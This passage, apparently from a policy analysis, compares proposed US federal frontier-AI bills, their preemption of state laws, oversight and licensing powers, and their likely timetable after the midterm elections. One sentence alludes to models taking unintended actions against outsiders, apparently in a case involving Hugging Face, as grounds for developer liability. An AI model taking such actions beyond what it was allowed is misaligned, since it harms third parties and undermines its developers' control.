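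The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's bill would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. It would make developers liable when their models took unintended actions against outsiders, so a company in Hugging Face's position could have a federal claim. Regulators could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities and require human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

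These powers cover far more of development than any current state law does. Under the bills, Congress would oversee how companies build frontier models, as Frazier proposes, but states could do so too, contrary to his proposal. If the federal regulator approved a model and California's legislature banned it, the developer could face the choice that Frazier warned about. A federal floor would not prevent that, though the company could challenge California's law under the dormant Commerce Clause.

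Supporters of a floor can reply that no state has a ban of this kind, and that states would have less reason to pass one if federal rules were strong. The SAFE AI Act's timetable is another reason to keep state laws, because a ceiling that took effect at once would displace them long before most of the federal measures began. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028, eight months after Illinois's audit requirement.

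A federal floor also need not duplicate paperwork, since the three state frontier laws already allow for an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. Congress could write its rule to meet the states' conditions and let the states decide whether to require more.

### After the midterm elections

The sponsors may bring preemption back when they look for votes. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, although she says they are still talking. He had wanted a bipartisan bill to preempt state law, so the removal of preemption may explain his absence. In early December, the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, and Maloy was its only Republican sponsor.

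Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new Democratic majorities will need both Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and the signature of a president who has campaigned against state AI laws. Republicans could ask for preemption in return. Democrats could then offer to displace only the state duties that a federal law duplicated, as Bullock advises.

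The White House has moved towards stricter oversight of developers. Hashim and colleagues describe Schiff's licensing bill as a formal version of the Trump administration's existing approach to new models. They report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. New York's frontier law takes effect on 1 January 2027.
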